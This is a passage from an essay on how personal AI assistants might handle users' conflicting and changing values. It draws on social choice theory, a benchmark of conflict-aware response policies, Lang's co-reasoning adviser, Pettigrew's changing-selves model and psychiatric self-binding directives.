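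Branwen also writes that if the model captures someone's personality, values and preferences, "you can trust it as much as you trust yourself". But Frankfurt's unwilling addict has good reason not to trust himself near the drug, and a faithful copy of him that could make purchases might buy it. Branwen could answer that a guardian angel should do what its user would do, only better, and should help him develop his ideals. But a model can do that only if it knows which of his desires to improve on, and people like Ana haven't decided that. One of Branwen's suggestions for organisations might help more. He imagines a model that has learned the views of every member of Congress and can stage a debate among them before a vote. Ana's model could stage a debate over how to weigh her career, her family and her novel, and show her the arguments without deciding for her.

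### When nobody can ask the patient

When a patient is unconscious and has left no clear instructions, doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted, and relatives often find it hard to say. An earlier proposal, the patient preference predictor, would estimate the patient's wishes from what people of similar age and background tend to want. Critics objected that such a prediction could be accurate on average and still have nothing to do with the patient's own values or reasons.

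Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) responded with *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor*, which proposes training a language model on material specific to the patient, such as past treatment decisions and the patient's writing, to predict which treatment that person would choose. They argue that this is technically feasible and would reflect the patient's own reasons better than population statistics do. Their proposal answers the critics well as long as the material all supports the same choice.

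Suppose a woman with lung disease wrote four years ago that she would never want to be kept alive by a ventilator. Last winter she accepted one for nine days and afterwards told her son she was glad. In the spring she told a friend that she couldn't go through it again. Trusting her newest statement would mean refusing the ventilator, while trusting what she chose when she needed one would mean accepting it. Both rules are defensible, and the model can't ask her whether she meant "never", "never for long" or "not unless I'd get home afterwards". If a guardian angel settled Ana's conflict wrongly, she could tell it the next morning, but this patient may never be able to object.

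A prediction such as "70% likely to refuse" would leave out the reason for the uncertainty, which is what her son most needs to know. The model may have had little evidence, she may have been undecided, or she may have been willing to accept a short spell on the ventilator but not a long one. Only the last possibility gives him a definite question for the doctors, which is how long she is likely to need it. The system would help him more by showing the three statements, with their dates and circumstances, next to any prediction. This would leave relatives with more of the burden of deciding, and easing that burden is one of the attractions of the idea. A single confident answer would be easier for her son to live with, but if she was of two minds, that confidence would not reflect her own view.

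## How an assistant can act when the user's wishes conflict

A sceptic could accept that Ana has three priorities and still think that a plural model only postpones the choice between them. She can take only one job, and if her assistant doesn't reply to the recruiter, the offer will lapse. The sceptic would argue that if the assistant must eventually turn three priorities into one action, it might as well store a single ranking from the start.

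The sceptic is right that an assistant has to act, but sending "Could we have another week?" is also an action, and it doesn't require ranking the jobs. An assistant that had already reduced Ana's priorities to one ranking would have no reason to send it. Reducing her priorities early also hides the important decision of how to combine them.

### Five rules for combining priorities

The table applies five rules to Ana's scores for the post abroad (A), her present job (B) and part-time work (C).

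| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 15 | 17 | 18 | C |
| Add the scores, counting career twice | 25 | 23 | 19 | A |
| Multiply the scores | 40 | 108 | 70 | B |
| Majority of priorities in each pair | beats B | beats C | beats A | None |
| Unanimity of priorities | unranked | unranked | unranked | None |

All five rules use the same nine scores, yet each job wins under one of them and two rules produce no winner.

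Adding the scores makes sense only if a point is worth the same in every column, but the scale from 0 to 10 was chosen only for convenience. If Ana had scored her novel out of five, the totals would be 13, 16 and 13, and her present job would rank first even though her opinion of the jobs hadn't changed.

One response is to give every column equal weight. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses variance voting, which rescales the scores so that they are equally spread out in every column before adding them. Part-time work then wins whether Ana scores her novel out of five or out of ten, so the choice of units no longer matters. But giving every priority equal weight is itself a judgement about Ana, and it would suit her badly if she cared about her career much less than about the other two.

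Multiplying the scores comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which he multiplied together what each negotiator would gain compared with what they would get if the talks failed. Units don't matter here, because halving every score for the novel halves all three products, so their order stays the same. The rule also favours balanced options, so the post abroad, with its single point for family, does badly.

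However, the result depends on the fallback. The products in the table assume that Ana would end up with zero on everything if she failed to reconcile her priorities. Suppose she would still write a little, worth 2 points for her novel. Subtracting those points from each option's novel score changes the products to 20, 0 and 56, so part-time work has the highest product. A more realistic fallback is her present job, which she keeps if she does nothing. Neither alternative improves on it for every priority, so she would stay where she is.

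Majority voting needs no common scale because it uses only the order of the jobs in each column, but this means it ignores the size of every difference. Job A's small lead over B for the novel (4 points against 2) counts as much as B's large lead over A for the family (9 against 1). Each job also comes first on one of Ana's priorities, second on another and last on the third, so no rule that uses only these rankings and treats all priorities and all jobs alike could pick a winner.

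The result of a vote also depends on how the assistant divides up the priorities. If it splits Ana's career into "salary" and "reputation", and both rank the jobs as her career did, then the post abroad beats her present job by three to one and ties with part-time work. No job now beats the post abroad, so the circle is gone. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe a similar problem for someone who follows whichever moral theory she finds most probable. Suppose she is 90% confident in utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall, but divides that confidence equally among ten versions of it. Each version then has 9%, so she would have to act on egoism, to which she gives only 10%.

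Unanimity assumes the least, and for these three jobs it gives no guidance at all.

A designer who picks one of these rules can therefore settle what kind of person Ana is without learning anything about her. Her assistant will treat her as a woman who wants to work part-time if he adds the scores, and as one who wants to stay if he multiplies them. Either calculation gives one self authority over the others, and this is harder to notice than when a philosopher argues for a real self, because nobody had to say which self was the real Ana. A designer with a view about working mothers could try several rules and keep the one whose answer he liked.

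Comparing the results of several rules is a partial remedy, and it also shows when a new option would help more than a better rule. The four-day week, with scores of 5, 10 and 6, has a higher total (21) and a higher product (300) than any of the original three jobs, and it beats each of them on two of the three priorities. It would lose to part-time work if her novel counted twice, but a result depends much less on the designer's choice of rule when this many rules agree on it.

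### Circular choices in real people

The numbers in Ana's table are invented, but some real people also choose in circles. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 college students to compare three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. One was very intelligent, plain and well off. Another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. The last was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. As with Ana's jobs, each candidate beat the next on two qualities out of three, and the last beat the first in the same way. Seventeen of the students made circular choices. May argued that utility theory could not describe many people's preferences even approximately, since a utility function cannot represent circular preferences.

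Most of the students chose consistently, and some of the circles may have been slips. When researchers retested a classic experiment on gambles with hundreds of participants, very few people repeated a circular pattern. Circles are easier to find when researchers design the options to produce them. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed sets of lotteries in which each lottery would probably pay more than the next, and the last would probably pay more than the first. They found that a circle could be the most common pattern of choice.

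It takes many questions to tell whether a person's preferences really run in a circle or one answer was a slip. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) gave participants each of Butler and Pogrebna's choices 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. An assistant could not ask Ana to compare jobs that many times, so if her answers go round in a circle once, it should treat that as a reason to look at her priorities separately, not as a fact about her character.

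### Arrow's theorem inside one person

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a better voting rule would not solve the problem. His theorem is about combining several people's rankings into one, but in 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied it to a single person with several points of view. Vienneau (2009) works through an example of a divided person choosing among three actions.

Applied to Ana, the theorem says that if she has at least three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

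- The rule works whatever her priorities' rankings are.
- It always produces a complete and transitive overall ranking.
- If every priority ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how her priorities rank those two.
- No single priority always gets its way.

Some of these conditions are less compelling for a person than for a country. A ruler who always gets his way is a tyrant, but someone who always puts her children first may be devoted to them. The condition that uses only how priorities rank each pair of options also leaves out how strongly they favour one. This is reasonable for citizens, who can't feel each other's losses, but Ana may know that missing her daughter's last years at home would hurt more than missing a promotion. To the extent that she can make such comparisons, adding up scores makes sense.

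If she can't make them, her assistant can stop requiring a complete ranking. Unanimity meets every other condition, and a person with gaps in her preferences need not be irrational. Arrow's theorem therefore shows that an assistant needs more than a set of rankings to recommend one option in every case, but it doesn't show that divided people are bound to choose badly.

### Agreement across situations

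An assistant may know a good deal about what Ana chooses and little about why. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to judge what is better for someone from inconsistent choices alone. They describe each choice by a menu $X$ and an ancillary condition $d$, which is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but should not affect what is good for the person. Examples are the order of the options, the default, and whether the person chooses today or a week ahead. If $C(X,d)$ is the set of options that the person is willing to choose, their criterion is

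$$x\,P^{*}\,y \quad \text{exactly when} \quad y \notin C(X,d) \ \text{ whenever both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are in } X$$

Option $x$ is better than option $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. If Ana picks the post abroad at lunchtime and her present job on Sunday, this criterion ranks neither above the other. It would still rank the post abroad with paid trips home (A+) above the same post without them (A) if she always preferred to have the trips.

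Bernheim and Rangel identify ancillary conditions by asking what would change if someone else made the choice. A red car is still red when a friend picks it for you, so its colour belongs to the option. "Chosen by Ana at lunchtime" is no longer true once her assistant chooses, so it belongs to the situation and is an ancillary condition. This test suits a personal assistant well because people use one to delegate choices.

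The criterion can never rank options in a circle, provided that we know what the person would choose from every finite menu. Suppose Ana chooses A over B, B over C and C over A when she sees the jobs in pairs. She must still choose one when she sees all three. If she takes A, she has chosen it when C was available, so the criterion no longer ranks C above A. It ranks A above B and B above C, and leaves A and C unranked.

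Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling what the person chose. If the person acts in each situation like a separate self with its own utility function, and could face any set of options in any situation, their criterion ranks one option above another exactly when every self prefers it. A designer can use the criterion without claiming that people actually have several selves.

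The weakness is that a single contrary choice removes a ranking. The more situations an assistant records, the fewer rankings will survive, and one click on a crowded train could cancel a preference that Ana has acted on for years. Bernheim and Rangel accept this, and allow analysts to exclude choices people made when confused or misled, provided they explicitly justify each exclusion. Misreading a salary would be a valid reason to exclude a choice, but procrastination probably would not, because whether Ana was procrastinating is the question in dispute. The remaining rankings are useful for identifying choices that Ana would clearly welcome, but much less useful for choosing among jobs she is torn between.

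### A parliament of priorities

Newberry and Ord's proposal gives the parties a reason to reach agreement, rather than only checking whether they agree. They designed it for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable she thinks it is. The delegates can trade votes and suggest new options before they vote. They are told that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. This deception can work because the delegates are imaginary, whereas members of a real parliament would soon notice it.

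In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She gives 40% probability to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to one on which pigs matter but clams do not, 10% to one on which all animals matter, and 20% to one that forbids eating pork. If she follows the most probable view, she orders the pie. If she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the clams, which have a 50% chance. The parliament would probably settle on the curry, because most delegates object strongly to pork, some object strongly to clams, and none objects strongly to lentils.

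The same procedure could help Ana choose among her jobs once the four-day week is available. Suppose each of her priorities has a third of the delegates. Without a deal, the career delegates would vote for the post abroad, the family delegates for the four-day week and the novel delegates for part-time work, and each job would have a one-in-three chance. The table compares the average score from that lottery with the score from a deal on the four-day week.

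| Priority | Lottery among the three favourites | Four-day week for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Career | 5.3 | 5 |
| Family | 6 | 10 |
| Novel | 6.7 | 6 |

The career and novel delegates would narrowly prefer the lottery. But the family delegates gain four points from a deal, so they can offer something in return, such as Sunday mornings for writing and a work trip each spring. If average scores are a fair measure of a gamble, each comparison uses only one column, and nobody has to decide how many career points equal one family point.

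Someone still has to decide how many delegates each priority gets. Newberry and Ord can use probabilities because rival moral theories can't all be right, and a person can be more or less confident in each. Ana isn't wondering whether her family or her novel is the correct priority, so her delegates would have to represent how important each one is. That brings back the weights that caused the difficulty.

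The majority circle can also arise in the parliament. Newberry and Ord show this with three theories whose rankings have exactly the pattern of Ana's three priorities, and they call the problem a major theoretical defect. Taking many decisions together reduces it, because a delegate can give way on a matter that is minor for her theory in exchange for support on an important one. In the extreme case, the parliament would meet once to plan a whole life, which is impossible in practice. If the parliament takes each decision separately, it can end up with a series of choices that every theory ranks below another series.

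Assistants face this second danger because they handle one message at a time. Accepting one late meeting does almost no harm to Ana's family, but accepting one every Tuesday for a year would do a great deal. An assistant could review such decisions together once a month and look for trades among them, without settling how many delegates her family deserves.

### Helping without choosing a winner

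An assistant can often help while the conflict remains open. Depending on the conflict, it can ask a question, give conditional advice, suggest a trial, or leave the decision for later. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, whether the assistant should advise not drinking or drinking moderately depends on whether the user has an early start the next day. The assistant could resolve this by asking one question or by giving advice for both possibilities.

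An assistant should ask about facts that would change its advice, and explain how they would change it. If it asks Ana "What are your goals?", she has more work to do and it learns little. It could instead ask, "Would your employer take you back after a year? If so, you could try the post without giving up your present job." Ana then has something to find out and knows why it matters.

Trials suit people who go back and forth between two approaches. Samir, another invented user in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, finds strict waiting rules for purchases exhausting, so he replaces them with a looser test of whether a purchase fits his values. He then buys things on impulse late at night and thinks about bringing the strict rules back. Each approach solves a problem that the other creates. An assistant could ask which purchases tempt him and suggest a two-week trial of a waiting period for only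 those purchases. If it became a burden, he could drop it without having failed at another system.

Yang and colleagues turned choices of this kind into a procedure for language models, the Conflict-Aware Action Policy. The model first reads the user's memories and request, notes what is uncertain and what information is missing, and picks one of six actions:

- commit to one answer
- give conditional advice
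- ask for clarification
- verify a disputed claim
- defer the decision
- suggest a reversible trial

The same model then writes a reply that carries out the action. Its instructions are to choose the least cautious action the evidence justifies, and to be more cautious when a mistake would have worse consequences. It has no advance information about which kind of conflict is involved.

Models picked quite different actions. Claude Sonnet 5 matched its actions most closely to the type of conflict. It suggested a trial in 68% of the cases where people go back and forth, gave conditional advice in 52% of those that depend on the setting, and chose verification in 74% of those where sources disagree. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed to one answer in 37% of the back-and-forth cases and 40% of the disputes between sources, although none of these cases has a single right answer. GPT-4o gave conditional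 advice in 68% of the back-and-forth cases, which is of limited use to someone like Ethan, who can't say whether he will still be logging his expenses next month.

The quality of the replies also improved unevenly. Sonnet 5 expressed more suitable confidence than when it answered directly, and included more of what mattered for the decision without inventing anything about the user. Gemini's confidence also became more suitable, but its replies left out more, so its overall score hardly changed. GPT-4o got better at expressing suitable confidence, asking questions and staying faithful to the memories, though it remained weakest on people who go back and forth.

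These gains are partly to be expected, because the marking scheme rewards conditional advice and targeted questions, and the policy prompts the model to consider both. GPT-5.4 was also the only judge in this comparison. The experiment shows that a short planning step can change how a model responds to a conflict, but nobody has tested whether users would make better decisions as a result.

### When asking does not help

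Some decisions can't wait for the user's answer. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to the driver would defeat its purpose and put people in danger. Ana's assistant faces milder cases, such as when the last cheap seat home for the weekend is about to sell out while she is in a meeting. Questions also take up the user's time and attention. Someone who has to approve every restaurant may start agreeing to the first suggestion, and the assistant would then record those answers as preferences.

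An assistant that is too sure of what the user wants may also fail to ask when it should. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a person sometimes makes mistakes, an assistant will remain under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. An assistant that stores only one best guess at Ana's preferences would therefore lack the representation of uncertainty it needs to leave the decision to her.

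But this proof assumes that the person has a utility function which the assistant is trying to learn. If Ana has no preference between two jobs, asking her which she prefers can't reveal one. She may say "abroad" because she has just had a dull morning at work, and the assistant would be wrong to treat this as a preference she had all along. It can still ask about things she does know, such as how long she could bear to be away, or which losses she would regret even if everything went well.

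Wang distinguishes picking an option from resolving a hard choice. Someone who tosses a coin picks an option but has no more of a preference than before. To resolve the choice, she has to come to prefer one option through deliberation, even though she has learned no new facts. People do this by reconsidering their aims and reordering their priorities. If Sartre's student decides in this way to join the Free French, he has also partly decided what kind of person to be.

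According to Wang, no existing AI system can do this, because people design the methods by which such systems change their objectives. He states this as fact, based on expert judgement, and does not try to prove it. He also gives reasons not to build systems that could do it. Their goals might drift from ours and become harder to trace, and people may want to keep some decisions about values for themselves.

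A personal assistant can't finish deliberating on a user's behalf, however advanced the technology becomes. Suppose a future system could weigh Ana's three priorities, change its own objectives and come to prefer the post abroad. That preference would be the system's, and Ana would still have none unless she thought about the reasons for it and came to share them. An assistant can help her deliberate by gathering facts or describing an ordinary week in each job.

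People sometimes want somebody else to choose, though. A couple who can't decide between Lisbon and Barcelona may be delighted if a friend books one, because they authorised the choice and little depends on it. The friend doesn't claim to have discovered where they really wanted to go. An assistant can do the same for Ana's holiday or phone colour, as long as it records "the assistant picked Lisbon" and not "Ana prefers Lisbon".

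### A procedure based on stakes and reversibility

The following procedure is a synthesis of these proposals, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. The assistant corrects factual mistakes and checks whether the conflict disappears once it knows the setting.
2. It removes any option that is worse than another under every reasonable weighting of the user's priorities, and looks for new options that might suit all of them better.
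3. It compares the results of several rules. If they agree, it recommends that option, and acts on it if the user has authorised it to make decisions of that kind.
4. If they disagree, it chooses an action according to how much is at stake and how easily the user could undo the result.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Little at stake | Pick an option and tell the user | Ask if the user can answer quickly, and otherwise pick |
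| Much at stake | Suggest a trial with a date for reviewing it | Set out the options and leave the decision to the user |

Flanigan and Si's total $r$ could serve as a rough measure of the stakes, since it was far larger for Ana's choice of job than for the colour of her phone. Whether she can undo a choice depends on facts about the world, such as notice periods and school places. A year abroad is a trial only if she can come back to something like her present life.

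When the stakes are high and the assistant can't reach the user, it should try to delay the decision. If it can't delay, it could follow any instruction she has left for such cases, although an instruction may no longer reflect what she wants. If she has left no instruction, it should prefer the option that leaves her the most freedom to change course. For small decisions that keep recurring, such as the late meetings on Tuesdays, it should judge the stakes of the whole series.

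When the recruiter writes and Ana tells her assistant to deal with her messages, the procedure would stop it from accepting the job. The assistant would thank the recruiter, ask when he needs a decision and whether the company would pay for trips home, and tell Ana what it had done. It could also suggest asking her employer about a four-day week, but it should not contact them about it without her permission.

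Waiting also favours one option, because Ana keeps her present job if the deadline passes. An assistant that always waited would repeatedly favour whatever she already had. The assistant should therefore tell her when the offer expires and what will happen if she does nothing, early enough for her to ask for an extension.

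## Past, present and future wishes when a person's values change

Suppose Ana turns down the job abroad. That evening she tells her assistant, "If I start talking about moving again, remind me that I want these years with my daughter." Five months later the recruiter writes to her about a similar job, and Ana asks for help applying. The assistant reminds her of what she said. She replies that she no longer sees it that way and wants to continue with the application.

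An assistant that keeps both of Ana's statements with their dates still has to decide whether to help her. She may have changed her mind since the winter, or she may be making excuses for something she will regret by the weekend, and she could use the same words in either case.

### An adviser with two models of its user

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. He imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of her as she is now and one of her aspirational self, the person she is trying to become. The adviser builds both from what she says about herself, and perhaps from records of her behaviour, and it can revise them. When she asks what to do, it gives the answer it estimates is most likely to narrow the gap between the two models.

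The problem appears when the user rejects the models. In Lang's example, a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered her. The adviser's model of her aspirational self has gone back to being vegetarian, so it reminds her of that ideal. She answers that she doesn't recognise herself in it. She isn't asking the adviser to put her appetite ahead of her ideals, because she denies that these are her ideals. Lang sees three possible explanations:

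- The models were wrong. Perhaps she once gave up meat to save money, and the adviser mistook this for a principle.
- The models were right, but her values have really changed.
- The models are still right, and she is denying it because she finds the ideal hard to live up to or doesn't know herself well.

The adviser can separate the first two by listening for whether the user says "I never believed that" or "I no longer believe that", provided she is honest and knows her own mind. Someone excusing a lapse may say either. Lang discusses a user who asks for utilitarian advice, hears that he should give away much more of his money, and concludes that utilitarianism asks too much of people. He may have discovered what he really thinks about morality, or he may have moved from "I find this unbearably costly" to "this theory is too demanding" because the second sounds better.

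No fixed policy handles all these cases. An adviser that always keeps the original values, which Lang calls dropping anchor, would keep recommending vegetarian meals to a vegetarian who had thought carefully about eating meat and changed her mind. An adviser that always adopts the latest values, which he calls chasing the horizon, would give up any ideal the first time the user found it inconvenient.

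Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of inner conflict to tell a lapse from a change. In what Callard calls an extrinsic conflict, circumstances prevent someone from having both of two things she values. A visitor with one day in a town may have to choose between a mountain walk and a concert, but her love of music doesn't count against her love of mountains. In an intrinsic conflict, the two desires oppose each other, and having both seems to require someone to be "two valuers at once". The taste of meat is no reason to eat it from the vegetarian's main point of view, but it is an excellent reason from her other one. She can't settle the matter by weighing the two desires, because what is a reason from one point of view isn't a reason from the other.

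Callard thinks that people with two conflicting points of view show weakness of will when they act from the one they have not endorsed. An aspirant instead tries to overcome the conflict by learning to value something she doesn't yet fully value. Someone learning to love music, for example, can't yet give the reasons a music lover would give. Teachers can help her, but she has to do the learning herself.

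Lang therefore tells the adviser to find out first whether the conflict is extrinsic or intrinsic. If it is extrinsic, the adviser can rule out weakness of will. Ana's conflict is extrinsic because her career and family compete for her time, but neither makes the other seem worthless to her. When she reopens the question of moving, she is probably returning to a hard choice, and her assistant has little reason to treat her as weak-willed. If the conflict is intrinsic, the adviser should normally support the point of view that the user has endorsed on reflection. Lang allows exceptions because the point of view the user hasn't endorsed may be the beginning of a new value, as Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim was.

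His answer to the Anchoring Problem is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. The adviser might ask the would-be utilitarian what he felt when it suggested giving more, and whether he had lived up to other ideals that once seemed too demanding. It asks for more justification when a change is abrupt, large and poorly explained. The user has to defend only the claim that his values have changed, not the new values themselves. A feeling of having betrayed himself suggests a lapse, while a feeling that the old ideal now belongs to someone else suggests a real change. Neither feeling is conclusive, since Huck felt guilty too. The adviser never forbids the user to do anything, and if the evidence remains unclear, it leaves its models as they are and waits.

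### Who has to prove what

Lang's proposal is better than either fixed policy, but the developer will usually have to decide what counts as abrupt or poorly explained. Lang accepts that an adviser can't be neutral here because it needs some theory of how values change. He argues that users can't be allowed to personalise that theory, because an adviser that used its theory to approve a change in the theory would give up the authority behind its approval. In a reply to a critic, he suggests that developers could disclose the theory and advertise the adviser as "Callardian". That is honest, but few users would guess from the label how hard they might have to argue before the adviser accepted a change in their values.

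The burden of proof also falls more heavily on new values. The user's original values entered the model because she mentioned them in an interview or ticked a box, and nobody asked her to defend them. She has to defend her new values under questioning, and if the case is unclear, the old ones stay. Lang mentions that one might defend a principle of conserving older values but doesn't argue for one, yet his rule for unclear cases has much the same effect. The rule also favours people who argue well. A lawyer can quickly persuade her adviser to accept her new values, whereas someone who knows only that her old ideal no longer moves her may fail to.

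The adviser also has a better memory than the user. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, Queloz (2025) criticised Lang's proposal for overlooking such inequalities of power. He imagines an adviser telling its user that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that her present view is an outlier. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2026) replied that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist. The user should take it seriously if thirty friends and relatives told her the same thing, or if she found the same pattern in her own diaries.

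Lang is right about one of his three explanations. If she claims that she never wanted to be a vegetarian, 132 statements to the contrary are strong evidence against her. But if she says that she no longer wants to be one, they are very weak evidence either way, because we would expect the same 132 statements whether she had changed her mind or was excusing a lapse. Every real change is an outlier at first, just as her first day as a vegetarian followed thousands of recorded meals with meat. The adviser would learn more from earlier occasions when she disowned the ideal and came back to it a week later.

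Lang's rule of consistency is much weaker than the economist's. It assumes only that someone who held a value last month still holds it unless something has changed, and it doesn't require all of her values to agree. But co-reasoning may still bring back a single authoritative self, because Lang's adviser measures progress towards one aspirational self. Lang acknowledges that a person's picture of who she wants to be may be contradictory. If Ana hopes to become both a leading lawyer and a serious novelist, advice that brings her closer to one may take her further from the other. An adviser that represented both hopes would need a separate model of each aspirational self, and it could no longer settle on one piece of advice by trying to narrow the gap between Ana and who she wants to be.

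Ana can withdraw her application, so her assistant can help with the form and keep both statements without deciding tonight whether her values have changed. It can also ask whether she would give each instruction again today, the older one as well as the newer one.

Two deathbed cases in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) show why suddenness is a poor test of whether someone's values have changed. Bill, a lifelong atheist, has valued facing death without the comforts of religion, but when he is dying, he is terrified and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is keeping him from acting on them. Brenda, another atheist, visits the Vatican as an art lover and is deeply moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà*. She goes back to it every day and comes to believe in God. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident, and she too asks for a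 priest.

Brenda's values changed about as abruptly as values can, and most of us would still call the priest for her without hesitation. Unlike Bill, she wasn't frightened when she changed, so an assistant should pay more attention to the circumstances of a change than to its speed. Even so, it would be cruel to answer Bill with "I told you so." If the people at his bedside wrongly decide that he is only tempted, he dies without a comfort he sincerely wanted and has no chance to correct them.

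### The nobleman's promise

Some people foresee that their values will change and try to prevent their later selves from acting on the new ones. The best-known example is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will "automatically give away the land" (quoted in *Parfit and the Russians*) and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to think of the man who asks as "only his corrupted later self" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises*, 2016).

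Years later he does ask. Normally, someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. His wife believes that she can't be released, because the man she made her promise to no longer exists.

Parfit thought her view made sense because of his theory of what connects a person to their past. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he argues that personal identity consists only of psychological and physical continuity, and that the connections between a person at two times can be stronger or weaker. When they are very weak, we may regard the later self as someone else.

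But this reasoning also helps the older man. Parfit held in the same essay that weak connections make past commitments less binding. If the middle-aged landowner is a different person, the young socialist was giving away somebody else's land. His wife may still owe the young man something, but it is unclear why the older man should lose his land for it.

Our sympathy for the wife may also depend on whether we approve of giving the land to the peasants. If the young nobleman had despised charity, made her promise never to let him give the peasants anything, and then grown kinder with age, I suspect far fewer readers would want her to keep her promise.

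### When a choice changes the chooser

The nobleman expected his values to change whatever he did, but sometimes the decision itself causes the change. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew's blog post summarising his book, gives becoming a parent and emigrating as examples. It cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join. If Ana moves abroad, she may adopt values that she doesn't hold now, and those values may make her glad she moved.

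The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences personally transformative. She adds that they often teach people what the new life is like for them, which they could not have known beforehand. Ana's assistant can collect reports from a hundred people who took similar posts, but Paul doubts that people can choose authentically by deferring to such reports when deciding their own future. She suggests that they may instead have to ask whether they want to find out who they would become. Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that a better assistant would not remove the difficulty, because if the values of the options don't already determine the rational choice, help from AI doesn't change that.

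Even if Ana will be glad she went, that doesn't by itself mean she should go. In an example from Pettigrew, a woman has a virus that would give a child she conceived now a very high risk of cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she didn't have the other, so her later gladness can't justify refusing to wait. In another of his examples, a writer knows that working on her novel will raise her literary standards above anything she can achieve. Whether or not she writes it, she will wish she had made the other choice. The same could happen to Ana with her own novel.

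Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. Her present self makes the decisions for the moment and will later hand that power on. It uses its own beliefs about the facts, but it should take a weighted average of what all the selves value:

$$U(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,U_i(x), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Here $U_i(x)$ is the value her self at time $i$ would give to option $x$ if she chose it, and $\alpha_i$ is that self's weight.

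His main example is a woman choosing between conservation work and training as a police officer. She values independence slightly less than conformity, but still enough to find police work frustrating as she is now. She also knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. Pettigrew supposes that conservation work is worth 6 to each of her selves. Police work is worth 2 to her past and present selves and 18 to the self she would become in the police. If $\alpha$ is the weight of that future self, the value of joining the police is

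$$2(1-\alpha) + 18\alpha = 2 + 16\alpha$$

which exceeds 6 when $\alpha$ is greater than one quarter.

| Weight of the future self | Police | Conservation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | Conservation |
| 1/5 | 5.2 | 6 | Conservation |
| 1/3 (all selves equal) | 7.3 | 6 | Police |
| 1/2 | 10 | 6 | Police |

The calculation also requires a common scale for different selves. If the future police officer's 18 were worth only 9 on her present self's scale, the threshold would rise from one quarter to four sevenths, and equal weights would favour conservation. Pettigrew argues that such comparisons are possible, but an assistant would have to make them for a self that doesn't exist yet.

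Pettigrew finds almost no rule of rationality that fixes how much weight to give past, present and future selves, so he offers considerations for people to reflect on. Equal weights can have ugly results. If someone could either reduce the oppression around her or learn to approve of it, equal weighting might favor learning to approve. He therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose relevant values are far from one's present ones. Selves that share fewer memories and beliefs with the present self may also count for less.

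He also gives past selves some weight, unlike philosophers such as Richard Brandt, who thought it strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. In Pettigrew's example, a young woman spent years practising music when she could have been with her friends, but has just lost all interest in it and wants to study physics. She still benefits from sacrifices her earlier selves made, including the schoolwork that won her a place at university. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably consider what those selves wanted, as a granddaughter may consider the wishes of a grandmother who gave up a great deal for her. If Ana ever loses interest in her novel, she might likewise give some weight to the early mornings she has already spent on it.

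An assistant that followed the suggestion about distant values would have to give some users opposite advice at different ages. In a case modelled on the Russian's, a young man can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that when he retires he will want his children to have it. His future self's values are far from his own, so he gives them little weight and signs. Pettigrew thinks this is right. But at retirement, by the same rule, he would give little weight to the values of the young man who signed. Each self applies the rule correctly and gets the answer it wanted, and the earlier one prevails because it acted first. The rule doesn't determine which self's answer the assistant should enforce.

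### Binding a later episode of illness

Psychiatric patients already face this question. A self-binding directive is a document in which someone with a recurring mental illness instructs clinicians to overrule their refusal of treatment during a future severe episode. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) thought it was a good idea to respect a person's advance care plan even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode, 120 (13%) were undecided and 90 (10%) were against it.

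The researchers then studied the reasons that 565 of them had given.

| View | People | Most common reason or concern |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 (82%) | Illness distorts their thinking (89% of this group) |
| Ambivalent | 37 (7%) | Practical problems in writing or applying a directive (97%) |
| Against | 65 (12%) | Practical problems (51%) |

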